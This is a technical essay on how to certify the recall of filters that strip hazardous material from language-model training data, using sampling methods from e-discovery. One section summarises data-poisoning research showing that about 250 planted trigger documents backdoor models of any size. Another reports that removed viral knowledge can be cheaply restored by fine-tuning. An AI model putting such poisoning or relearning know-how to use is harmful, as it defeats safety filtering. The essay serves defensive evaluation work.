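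Rathi and Radford introduced errors into a more realistic filter. They took the labels of their best token classifier, flipped a random share of them and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. The first added errors did the most damage, and further ones mattered progressively less. These results don't isolate the effect of recall, because a flip rate of 5% puts back 5% of the tokens that the classifier would have removed but also removes 5% of those it would have kept, which changes precision too. The classifier also disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens before any flips, so they didn't test very low error rates.

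A real classifier's mistakes are also more likely to cluster than random flips are. A filter with 95% recall might miss 5% of the text on every topic, or it might miss one topic completely and catch everything else. In the second case the model could learn that topic almost as well as if there had been no filter. *DETER* lists the effect of missed subdomains among the questions its experiments leave open.

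Rathi and Radford also lowered their classifier's threshold in steps to remove larger shares of the corpus. The more aggressive filters lowered performance in all areas, but with enough training they gave a better trade-off between reducing medical performance and preserving general performance. Rathi and Radford explain that such a filter removes nearly all the target text but leaves some of the harmless text, from which a large model can still learn what it needs.

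They conclude that even a weak classifier can filter effectively if the threshold is low enough and the model large enough. That may be right, but they varied the threshold of their strongest classifier, so the evidence for weak ones is indirect. In a separate comparison where every classifier removed exactly 20% of the tokens, the better classifiers still made better filters.

### Percentages and counts

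A filter with 99% recall can leave ten harmful documents in a corpus or a hundred thousand, depending on how many there were to start with. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour, suggests that the number left may matter more than the percentage removed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, and checked whether the trained model produced gibberish when given the phrase.

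The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If an attacker planted 25,000 such documents, a filter with 99% recall would leave 250 of them, enough for the attack to work. To leave no more than 100, the filter would need 99.6% recall.

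But poisoned documents are a special case because they all contain the same simple association, and the trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so nothing in the clean text contradicts it. Ordinary target documents cover many facts in different words, and a model may need a lot of them before it can do anything dangerous. It could also need fewer, since the rest of the corpus covers related subjects such as general biology but not the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that they studied only a narrow range of behaviours and did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

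Some evidence suggests that small amounts of ordinary text matter too. In *DETER*, the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after further training on about 100,000 tokens of them, roughly the length of a novel. But this training was concentrated at the end, and the same text scattered over a whole corpus might have much less effect.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied scattered text directly by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into a corpus between one and 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus, so in this experiment the text's share of the training data mattered as well as the count. The models could also forget texts that appeared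 only early in training.

The two results may differ because memorising a particular passage is a different task from learning a trigger. Neither involved dangerous knowledge, so it isn't clear which is the better guide. In both cases, though, the quantity that mattered was something other than recall, as three corpora with the same 99% recall illustrate:

| Documents in the corpus | Target documents | Missed at 99% recall | Share of the remaining corpus |
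|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 | about 1 in 10 million |

The first and third corpora are equally risky if only the count matters, while the first and second are equally risky if only the share matters. The share in the last column is the elusion rate, which is a misleading measure of a filter's quality but a reasonable measure of what the model is exposed to.

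A developer can calculate the required recall from the number of misses that seems tolerable. If that number is 1,000 and the corpus contains 100,000 target documents, recall must be at least 99%. If the corpus contains 4 million, about as many as the results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest for theirs, recall must be at least 99.975%. No experiment has yet shown how many misses are tolerable for a real hazard. The recall levels that courts accept don't help, because courts weigh the needs of a lawsuit against its cost.

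A certificate should give both a lower bound on recall and an upper bound on the number of target documents that remain after filtering. The number remaining can't replace recall, because it can be low even when the filter removes nothing. For example, a corpus with only 500 target documents would meet a limit of 1,000 without any filter.

### When perfect recall is not enough

Even if a filter removes every target document, someone with access to the model's weights can train the model on the missing material. Maiwald and colleagues tested what it would take to do this. Their broadest filter removed all the proteins that the source database lists as viral, along with their close relatives, so its recall was essentially perfect by the database's definition. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data.

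The filter worked, and it had more effect on larger models. At 3 billion parameters, the models trained without viral proteins were clearly worse at predicting both viral sequences and the effects of mutations in them, while the results for other proteins hardly changed. But when the researchers trained the filtered models further on the withheld proteins, the models recovered almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most about 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost less than 80 US dollars. The estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data, most of which is public in this field. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it could become an obstacle for much larger ones.

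Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that brief further training restored some of the knowledge that developers had excluded from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*). Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that even complete filtering can't by itself guarantee slow relearning (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*). They also dispute how much of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured came from O'Brien's filter.

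Two models whose filters have the same certified recall can therefore pose very different risks, depending on who can retrain them and how easily those people can get the missing data. Tests of the model itself come closer to measuring that risk, but Maiwald and colleagues call their measures proxies and note that no benchmark yet connects them to biological risk.

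## Estimating recall from a random sample

A developer who has written the definition and finalized the filter can estimate its recall in two ways. In the direct method, the developer samples the whole corpus and measures what share of the sampled target documents the filter removed. In the elusion-based method, the developer samples only the null set (the documents the filter kept), estimates how many target documents the filter missed, and compares that with the number it caught. The elusion-based method saves very little labelling for a filter that removes a small part of a large corpus, and it offers more ways to overstate recall, though lawyers often prefer it because it seems to need less labelling.

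### Sampling the whole corpus

The direct method is to draw a uniform random sample from the unfiltered corpus and have labellers identify the target documents in it. The documents they identify are a random sample of all target documents in the corpus, so the share that the filter removed estimates its recall.

A filter with a true recall of 95% removes a randomly chosen target document with probability 0.95, and all 59 documents in a random sample of targets with probability 0.95^59, which is just under 5%. A developer whose filter removed all 59 can therefore claim a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Claiming at least 99% with the same confidence takes a sample of 299 target documents, all removed, because 0.99^299 is also just under 5%.

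If the filter missed some of the sampled documents, the developer can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. It is the exact calculation behind the earlier bound of 92.4% for 97 documents out of 100. Suppose the sample contains m target documents and the filter removed x of them. The lower bound is the value L that solves

sum over k from x to m of C(m, k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(m − k) = 0.05

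where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of m. The left side is the probability that a filter with recall L would remove x or more of the m documents. When x equals m, the equation shrinks to L^m = 0.05, which gives the figures of 59 and 299. Each miss raises the number of target documents required:

| Misses in the sample | Target documents needed to certify 95% | Target documents needed to certify 99% |
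|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

The smallest sample is usually a bad choice, because a good filter will often fail the test. A filter with 98% recall has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 documents. With 208 documents and an allowance of five misses, the same filter passes 76% of the time, and the risk of certifying a filter with less than 95% recall is still under 5%. The developer has to choose the sample size in advance, since drawing more documents after each failure until the filter passes would make a false certificate more likely.

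*Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) makes this criticism of "accept-on-zero" tests in e-discovery, which a search passes only if the sample contains no misses. In its example, the test had to show recall of at least 70% with a 2.5% risk of error, and a search needed recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. By the same calculation, a filter needs 98.8% recall for an even chance of passing the 59-document test, and almost 99.8% for the 299-document test.

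The direct method takes more labelling when target documents are rarer, because labellers must read about m / prevalence documents to find m targets. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 59 targets takes about 5,900 labels and finding 299 takes about 29,900. Lawyers commonly estimate recall to within five percentage points, which requires about 400 relevant documents, or about 40,000 labels at that prevalence. Dimm notes that this much labelling can rival the work of the original search.

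### Sampling the null set

The elusion-based method uses a random sample of the documents the filter kept. If the developer labels n of them and finds no target material, the upper bound on elusion at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if all 3,000 documents in a sample are clean, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about one in 1,000 kept documents is target material. If the sample contains one target document, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

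Multiplying the limit by the size of the null set gives the largest plausible number of misses, and the lower bound on recall follows:

recall ≥ caught / (caught + elusion limit × size of null set)

The developer can rearrange this to find how many null-set documents to label, if none of them turns out to be target material. For a recall of r,

n ≈ 3 × (size of null set / caught) × r / (1 − r)

The last factor is 19 for a recall of 95% and 99 for a recall of 99%, so certifying 99% takes about five times as many labels as certifying 95%.

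O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed about 34.5 million documents and kept about 375.4 million. The formula also requires the number of target documents among the 34.5 million. Nobody has measured this with expert labels, so the table uses four assumptions and treats the number caught as known exactly. The last two columns show roughly how many documents the direct method would need if the filter caught every target document in the sample.

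| Assumed share of removals that are targets | Targets caught | Null-set sample for 95% | Null-set sample for 99% | Whole-corpus sample for 95% | Whole-corpus sample for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 15.2 million | 1,400 | 7,300 | 1,600 | 8,100 |
| 11% | 3.9 million | 5,500 | 28,500 | 6,200 | 31,400 |
| 1% | 345,000 | 62,000 | 323,000 | 70,000 | 355,000 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 2.1 million | 11 million | 2.4 million | 12 million |

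The 44% is the keyword list's precision on one of the researchers' test sets, and the 11% is the share of flagged web documents that a language model judged to be target material. The other two figures are invented but plausible for a narrower target. A developer who cares only about working instructions for a weapon might expect the filter to have caught 10,000 or fewer. The required sample varies by a factor of 1,500 between the first row and the last, although the filter, the corpus and the claimed recall are the same. A developer should therefore label a few hundred of the removed documents before planning anything else, since this takes little effort and shows roughly which row applies.

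The null-set sample is only about a tenth smaller than the whole-corpus sample in every row. The filter removed 8% of the corpus, so about 92% of a random sample of the whole corpus comes from the null set. Dimm similarly notes that an accept-on-zero test differs little from drawing a slightly larger sample from the full collection and requiring that the search found every relevant document in it.

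With the extra tenth, the developer no longer needs to know how many targets the filter caught. A direct sample also gives an upper limit on how many target documents remain, which a certificate should include. In the second row, about 5,700 of the 6,200 sampled documents would come from the null set. If none of those were targets, the developer could state, again with 95% confidence, that at most about 200,000 target documents remain.

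### When both counts are estimates

In practice, the developer must also estimate the number caught, so recall is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, and its uncertainty is easy to underestimate. Dimm describes proposals in e-discovery to save work by estimating the top and bottom of the ratio separately, from 385 documents each. When Grossman and Cormack simulated this at a prevalence of 1%, the estimates were often wrong by 25 percentage points or more. Dimm had also shown mathematically that a ratio method needs at least as large a sample as the direct method for the same margin of error.

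The errors also tend to go in one direction. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, considers a search that retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. Its recall is 25%. An evaluator who samples 100 documents from each group will on average find three relevant ones among those left behind, but the number varies from sample to sample. If the evaluator has the number caught exactly right, the recall estimates are:

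| Relevant documents found in the null-set sample | Probability | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 23% | 3,000 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% | 5,000 | 17% |

Finding two fewer missed documents than expected raises the estimate by 25 points, while finding two more lowers it by only eight. According to Webber, the estimate averages 31% over many samples, even though each of the two counts behind it is right on average. The bias is worst when prevalence is low and the sample is small, so evaluators can get higher estimates by labeling fewer documents. Someone who labels only a few null-set documents will probably find no misses and can report perfect recall. A confidence bound removes this incentive because a smaller sample gives a weaker bound.

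Another mistake is to pool samples drawn at different rates. Suppose a developer labels 10,000 of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed and finds 1,130 targets, then labels 10,000 of those they kept and finds ten. Pooling the samples gives a recall of 1,130 out of 1,140, or 99.1%. But each kept document in the sample represents about 37,500 documents, while each removed one represents only 3,450. Scaling up the counts gives 3.9 million targets caught and 375,000 missed, a recall of 91.2%. The formula for a single proportion is valid only if every document had the same chance of selection. The developer can sample the two groups at different rates, and can also divide each group by classifier score, but must then weight the results.

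Evaluators have often calculated a margin of error for the weighted estimate by assuming that it follows a bell curve. This works badly for rare documents because the possible estimates are not spread symmetrically. In the simplest version of the method, a sample with no target documents gives an elusion rate of zero and a margin of error of zero. Webber shows that for a single proportion estimated from 20 documents, the supposed 95% interval contained the true value only 85.1% of the time on average, and almost never when the proportion was extreme. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true value 97.7% of the time on average and at least 95% of the time for every proportion.

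Webber compared nine kinds of interval for recall and recommends one computed by simulation. For both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents, the evaluator starts with a weak assumption about how many are relevant, equivalent to having already seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one. The evaluator updates this with the sample and has a computer draw 40,000 pairs of plausible counts of relevant documents, one count for each group. Each pair gives a value for recall, and the middle 95% of these values form the interval. This interval was accurate under all the conditions Webber tested, including small collections with large samples.

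Webber judged the intervals mainly by whether they contained the true recall 95% of the time on average over many possible collections. A certificate needs a stricter standard, a method that works at least 95% of the time for whatever corpus the developer has. The difference is large when a sample of n documents contains no misses. A one-sided 95% limit computed with Webber's starting assumption would put elusion below about 1.9/n, while the exact limit is 3/n. If the true elusion were just above 1.9/n, about 15% of samples would contain no misses, and each of those samples would give a limit that is too low.

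A cruder method does give the guarantee. The developer computes separate exact bounds for the number of target documents caught and the number missed, each at 97.5% confidence. Each bound fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold together at least 95% of the time. Suppose labellers find 113 target documents in a random sample of 1,000 removed ones and none in 5,500 from the null set.

| | Number caught treated as known | Number caught estimated from the sample |
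|---|---|---|
| Target documents caught | 3.9 million | at least 3.24 million |
| Target documents missed | at most 204,000 | at most 252,000 |
| Certified recall | 95.0% | 92.8% |

To certify 95% again, the developer would have to label about 8,100 null-set documents instead of 5,500 and still find no misses. That is more than the 6,200 the direct method requires. The null-set sample sizes in the earlier table are therefore minimums, and the small reduction in labeling they seemed to offer can disappear once the developer allows for uncertainty about the number caught.

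### Why elusion tests overstate recall

The calculations so far assume that every caught document is a real target and that the null set contains every miss. In e-discovery, neither is usually true. After a one-phase review, a collection falls into three groups: documents that reviewers read and marked relevant, those they read and marked not relevant, and those nobody read. An elusion test samples only the third group. Recall is then the number marked relevant divided by the sum of that number and the estimated number of relevant documents among the unread.

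Douglas Forrest, an e-discovery consultant who has advised plaintiffs in large lawsuits, explains the problem with an invented example in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. In the example, expert reviewers check a sample from each of the three groups.

| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
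| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in the group | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test gives 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Correcting only the false positives in the first group would lower the elusion-based figure by two points. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers wrongly marked as not relevant, which the elusion test leaves out.

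The example is extreme, but researchers have found differences almost as large in a real case. The administrators of a failed Irish insurance company were suing its former auditors for about a billion dollars, and had to search more than 300 million documents. They chose review software developed by Grossman and Cormack. To get an Irish court to accept it, they had to show that it met the standard of the leading commercial tools. Experienced barristers ran parallel reviews with that software and with a leading commercial product, which Forrest identifies as Relativity's. The tests cost about €3 million. The research team estimated the commercial tool's recall with elusion tests that followed the manufacturer's instructions, and again with a broader test. In addition to relevant documents that nobody had read, the broader test counted those that the other tool had found and those that reviewers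 had mislabelled.

The resulting paper was *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by Tom O'Halloran, Grossman and three colleagues. According to ACEDS, its elusion-based recall estimates were higher than its broader estimates in five instances: 94% against 65%, 91% against 55%, 89% against 69%, 67% against 42%, and 40% against 24%. The paper calls it "pure fiction" to assume that the first reviewers had marked everything correctly.

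*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by the same team (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues), gives fuller results from the project, including both kinds of test for six categories of document. The team ran each elusion test twice, first with the reviewers who had done the original review and then with a different pair.

| Category | Broader test | Elusion test, same reviewers | Elusion test, different reviewers |
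|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

The elusion test with the original reviewers gave a higher recall estimate than the broader test in five of the six categories, though by only one point in one of them, and a lower estimate in category 4. Changing the reviewers didn't reliably help. It cut the estimate for category 9 from 91% to 40% but raised the estimate for category 7 from 67% to 93%. In a tenth category, which had no broader test, the two pairs of reviewers arrived at 89% and 15%. So elusion tests can be badly wrong in either direction, but those run by the original reviewers tended to overstate recall.

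Harbison and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives. Reviewers who check an elusion sample know that each relevant document they find will lower the reported recall, so they apply a stricter standard than in the main review, consciously or not. A vague definition of relevance makes this easier. In one ambiguously worded category, reviewers could justify marking almost every sampled document as not relevant, and the two tests gave recalls of 98% and 100%.

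The broader figures are also only estimates. They rest on judgements by fallible reviewers, and for the first and ninth categories they are several points higher in this paper than the 65% and 55% in the other. Grossman and Cormack also had a stake in the comparison. eDiscovery Today's *Three New TAR Articles* (2024) reproduces the abstract of the O'Halloran paper, which reports that their tool beat the commercial one on every measure. But the case against relying on elusion alone holds whichever tool was better, because an elusion sample contains none of the relevant documents that reviewers read and rejected.

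### What vendors and practitioners say

Relativity doesn't appear to have answered the study directly, but its *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* concedes the main point, warning that validation "does not check for human error" and advising users to run their own quality checks. Relativity offers an elusion-only test, which reports the elusion rate without a recall figure, and a broader test, which draws its sample from all the documents in the project and is the one it recommends to users who are unsure. Even in the broader test, reviewers do not look again at sampled documents that already have a label, because the software treats those labels as correct. The 300,000 wrongly rejected documents in Forrest's example would therefore still count as irrelevant.

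Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, recommend a single validation sample across the full corpus for reviews that combine several methods. This direct design avoids the problem as long as the labellers judge every sampled document afresh.

Other practitioners defend elusion testing as a narrower measurement. Forrest quotes a study from June 2026 in which the law firm Redgrave applied both approaches to one review. The elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert who labelled a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had treated each document, found a recall of 64%. Redgrave's lawyers write that the two figures "answer different questions", since the first concerns only what the algorithm discarded and the second also includes the contract reviewers' mistakes. That description is fair, but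 the software had labelled its figure "recall", and a reader would probably take 100% recall to mean that the review found every relevant document.

Lilith Bat-Leah, in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, prefers elusion tests because every sampled document contributes to the estimate, which makes the sample easier to plan. In Bat-Leah's example, a review has found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. If a sample of 1,078 unread documents contains three relevant ones, the estimated range for recall is 83% to 99%. Estimating recall to within five percentage points by sampling the whole collection would take about 5,000 documents. The two sample sizes are not directly comparable, because the smaller sample gives a much wider range. The calculation also assumes that the attorneys coded every document correctly.

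Bat-Leah also warns against fixing the size of an elusion sample by habit. Suppose a sample of 383 from 100,000 unread documents contains five relevant ones. That implies the review missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. Its recall is then between 91% and 99% if it found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it found 4,000.

### The same errors with a training filter

An elusion test misses documents that reviewers rejected by mistake. A pretraining filter has no reviewers who read each document, but a two-stage filter can have a similar gap. In the two-stage version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter, with the threshold at 0.5, the classifier would return to the corpus about 31 million of the documents that the keyword list flagged. A developer who samples only the 375 million documents that the list never flagged would miss any targets among those 31 million.

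False positives are a much bigger problem for a filter than for lawyers, who have read the documents they count as found. If a developer counted all 34.5 million removed documents as targets, a sample of about 620 null-set documents containing no targets would appear to certify 95% recall. But if 1% of the removed documents were targets, the same sample would be compatible with 345,000 targets caught and 1.8 million missed, a recall of 16%.

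The incentive to label strictly also applies here, and it especially affects a test that depends on finding no misses. In the earlier example with 5,500 null-set documents and 3.9 million targets caught, a single borderline document that labellers accept as target material lowers the certified recall from 95% to 92.3%. Labellers who know they are reading the null set, and that their employer hopes they will find nothing, may unintentionally decide such a case in the filter's favour. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that recall estimates are valid only if the judgements are independent of the process under test, and proposes mixing blinded assessments into the review.

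The direct method has a similar effect because labellers judge removed and kept documents together. If they drift towards a stricter reading of the definition, they will reject some documents that the filter caught as well as some that it missed. As Dimm points out, this drift affects both the numerator and the denominator of recall, whereas in a sample of the null set alone it can only raise the estimate. Labellers may still systematically misread the definition. A developer who samples the two groups separately can get the same protection by shuffling them together before labelling and hiding which group each document came from.

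## Reducing the sample when targets are rare

When target documents are very rare, a plain random sample needs more labels than most developers could afford. If O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter had caught only 10,000 targets, certifying 95% recall would take about 2.1 million labels from the null set. Statisticians have several ways to get a good estimate from far fewer labels, mostly by sampling more heavily from documents that a model rates as likely targets. But a more precise estimate doesn't always give a better guarantee, and the guarantee requires a minimum number of labels under any sampling design.

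Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that ruling out m missed documents in a null set of size N takes a number of labels proportional to N / m. This is true even if the auditor uses earlier labels to choose each document, and even if they also label everything the filter removed.

If an auditor labels q of N documents when there is nothing to find, the average document has a q / N chance of selection. The probability that the auditor labels any of the m documents least likely to be selected is therefore at most m × q / N. If those m documents are the misses and q is small, the auditor will probably see nothing wrong and certify a bad filter. Here N is 375 million and m is about 526, so an audit that passes a perfect filter 95% of the time and a bad one at most 5% of the time needs at least 640,000 labels. Uniform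 sampling is within a factor of about three of this minimum. Classifier scores can't remove the limit, because the misses may be exactly the documents that the classifier scores lowest.

### Stratified sampling by classifier score

In stratified sampling, the developer runs a classifier over the null set, divides the documents into bands by score, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h documents, and labellers find x_h targets among the n_h they read, the estimated total missed is

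missed = sum over h of N_h × x_h / n_h

This estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, because people supply the labels and each stratum counts according to its true size. A bad classifier only makes the estimate less precise. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when n_h is proportional to N_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h)), where p_h is the share of stratum h that is target material. This rule, called Neyman allocation, assigns more labels to strata that are large or contain a substantial mixture of target and harmless documents.

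In the invented example below, a filter has missed 47,500 targets in a null set of 375 million, and the developer divides 10,000 labels among the strata roughly according to the rule. The last column gives a separate 95% upper limit for each stratum.

| Score | Documents | True misses | Labels | Targets found | Estimated misses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 million | 20,000 | 700 | 14 | 20,000 | 31,000 |
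| Middle | 24 million | 24,000 | 3,800 | 4 | 25,000 | 58,000 |
| Low | 350 million | 3,500 | 5,500 | 0 | 0 | 191,000 |

The estimate of 45,000 is close to the truth, and its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is about 20,000. With 10,000 labels spread uniformly over the null set, the standard error would be about 42,000, so uniform sampling would need more than four times as many labels to match the stratified sample.

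The guarantee, however, is weaker than a uniform sample would probably give. The upper limits add up to 280,000, and two-thirds of that comes from the lowest stratum, which contains only 7% of the misses. A sample of 5,500 with no targets can't distinguish a stratum with 3,500 targets from one with 150,000, because even a tiny rate multiplied by 350 million is a large number. A uniform sample of 10,000 would most likely contain one target, and its upper limit would then be 178,000. This limit is lower because the uniform sample puts about 9,300 labels in the lowest stratum instead of 5,500. Adding separate limits is a crude way to combine them, and a joint calculation might narrow the gap, but the developer would still have improved precision in the upper strata by using labels that the guarantee needed in the lowest one.

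Leaving out the lowest stratum makes the required sample much smaller, but the certificate then no longer covers most of the corpus. Leaving it out also assumes that nothing scored so low could be a target.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested stratification on a problem much like measuring what a training-data filter misses. They applied a filter of ten keywords to 1.7 million online comments that were already labelled. It removed about a third of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it kept were toxic. The best stratified design needed about half as many labels as uniform sampling to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value. On six Reddit forums, where they stratified with a classifier trained on a different forum, stratification reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

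These gains apply to estimates whose intervals assume a bell curve, and to miss rates of 1.5% to 7%. A good training filter might have a miss rate a thousand times lower, and Wei and colleagues found that adding more strata did not help when targets were scarcer. Neyman allocation also depends on the rates the developer is trying to measure, which Wei and colleagues estimated from a small pilot sample in each stratum. To avoid concluding from a clean pilot that a stratum needs no more labels, they added one imaginary target and one imaginary harmless document to each pilot. This is a sensible precaution, but a clean pilot of 50 documents then gives an estimated rate of 1 in 52 whether the real rate is one in a thousand or one in a million.

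### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each document its own chance of selection, π_i, which is usually higher for documents with higher scores. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952, weights each target found by the inverse of that chance:

missed = sum of 1 / π_i over the targets found

A target that had a 1 in 200 chance of selection stands for 200 targets. The estimate is right on average as long as every document has some chance of selection.

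The estimate can still be wrong in almost every sample. Suppose a filter has caught 400,000 targets and missed 47,500, so its recall is 89.4%. Of the misses, 20,000 are among the million highest-scoring documents in the null set, which the developer samples at a rate of 1 in 200. The other 27,500 are scattered among 374 million documents, sampled at 1 in 74,800. The developer therefore labels about 5,000 documents from each region. If the first region's sample contains 100 targets, as expected, that region contributes 20,000 to the estimate of missed targets, and the rest of the estimate depends on the thinly sampled region.

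| Targets found in the thinly sampled region | Probability | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 20,000 | 95.2% |
| 1 | 25% | 94,800 | 80.8% |
| 2 | 5% | 169,600 | 70.2% |

A single document lowers the estimated recall by 14 points, and none of the likely results is near the truth. The most common result, no finds in the thinly sampled region, is also the most misleading. The usual variance formula then uses only the 100 finds that count for 200 each, and gives a 95% interval for recall of 94.4% to 96.1%.

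*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when it tested three model-guided designs on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, intervals that should have contained the true fraud rate 95% of the time did so in only 63% to 82% of 1,000 runs, depending on the design, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The guided designs fell short even though they spread half of their sampling probability evenly over the transactions. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. The paper's hypothesis is that the guided designs therefore seldom selected these frauds, and that samples without them understated both the fraud rate and the uncertainty of the estimate. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation.

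More moderate weights can narrow the interval. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Weighting by a risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, weights proportional to the score made the interval 46% narrower than sampling without the score, but weights proportional to the score's fourth power made it nearly three times wider than weights proportional to the score itself. Dobi and colleagues also give every item at least a small weight and flag days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate.

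*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses an estimate of the model's errors to choose the mixture of guided and uniform sampling, so that in large samples the result is at least as precise as with uniform sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines score weights with strata. On one image dataset with an error rate of 1%, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones, but plain importance sampling did better on another dataset. Both methods are designed to make estimation errors smaller on average, not to give a bound that holds in at least 95% of samples. A developer who wants both can draw part of the sample uniformly, compute the certified bound from that part alone, and use the rest to look for misses.

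### A language model as first reader

A strong language model can label far more documents than people can. Suppose a developer has one read a million random documents from the null set. The simplest estimate of elusion is the share that the model flags as targets, but this share also reflects the model's mistakes:

share flagged = s × elusion + f × (1 − elusion)

Here s is the share of targets that the model flags, and f is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. If elusion is 1 in 10,000, s is 90% and f is 1 in 1,000, the model flags about 1,090 documents in a million, of which only 90 are targets. The developer would conclude that the filter had missed 409,000 targets when the true number was 37,500.

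The estimate can also be too low. If the model never flags a harmless document but tends to miss the same targets as the filter, it might flag only a tenth of the missed targets, and the estimate would be 3,750. In either case, reading more documents only makes the wrong figure more precise. In an experiment on labelled television frames in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals computed from a model's predictions alone should have contained the true value in 95% of runs but did so in about 20%.

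Adding up a classifier's probabilities instead of counting its flags has the same weakness. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) estimate recall this way in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, and note that it assumes well-calibrated probabilities, which are rare. If a classifier's scores were too high by an average of 0.0001, they would add 37,500 imaginary misses to a null set of 375 million.

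The developer could measure s and f on documents that people have labelled, then solve the equation for elusion. This is an old correction from medical screening, but when targets are rare, s and f must be measured very accurately. In the example, a developer who estimated f at 0.11% instead of 0.10% would calculate a negative number of misses. Measuring s is no easier, because it must apply to the targets that the filter missed, which the developer can't find.

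Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two rates. People label a random sample of n null-set documents, which the model labels too, and the developer adds the average difference to the model's figure. With 1 for a target and 0 for anything else,

elusion = share flagged by the model + average of (human label − model label)

If the human labels are correct, the second term cancels the model's bias on average, however poor the model is. The two samples must come from the same population, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) points out, so the human-labeled sample can't come from a test set chosen for convenience.

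What determines the precision is how often the model and the labellers disagree. From the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the human part of the variance is approximately

(f + (1 − s) × elusion) / n

while a human sample without the model has a variance of about elusion / n. In the example, the corrected estimate would need ten times as many human labels as simply ignoring the model, because the model's false alarms are ten times as common as targets. It becomes worthwhile only when f is below about 1 in 11,000, and to halve the human labels f must be about 1 in 25,000. A developer can protect against a weak model by multiplying its labels by a number λ between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise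 as the human labels alone. With the best λ, the model in the example would save about 7% of the human labels.

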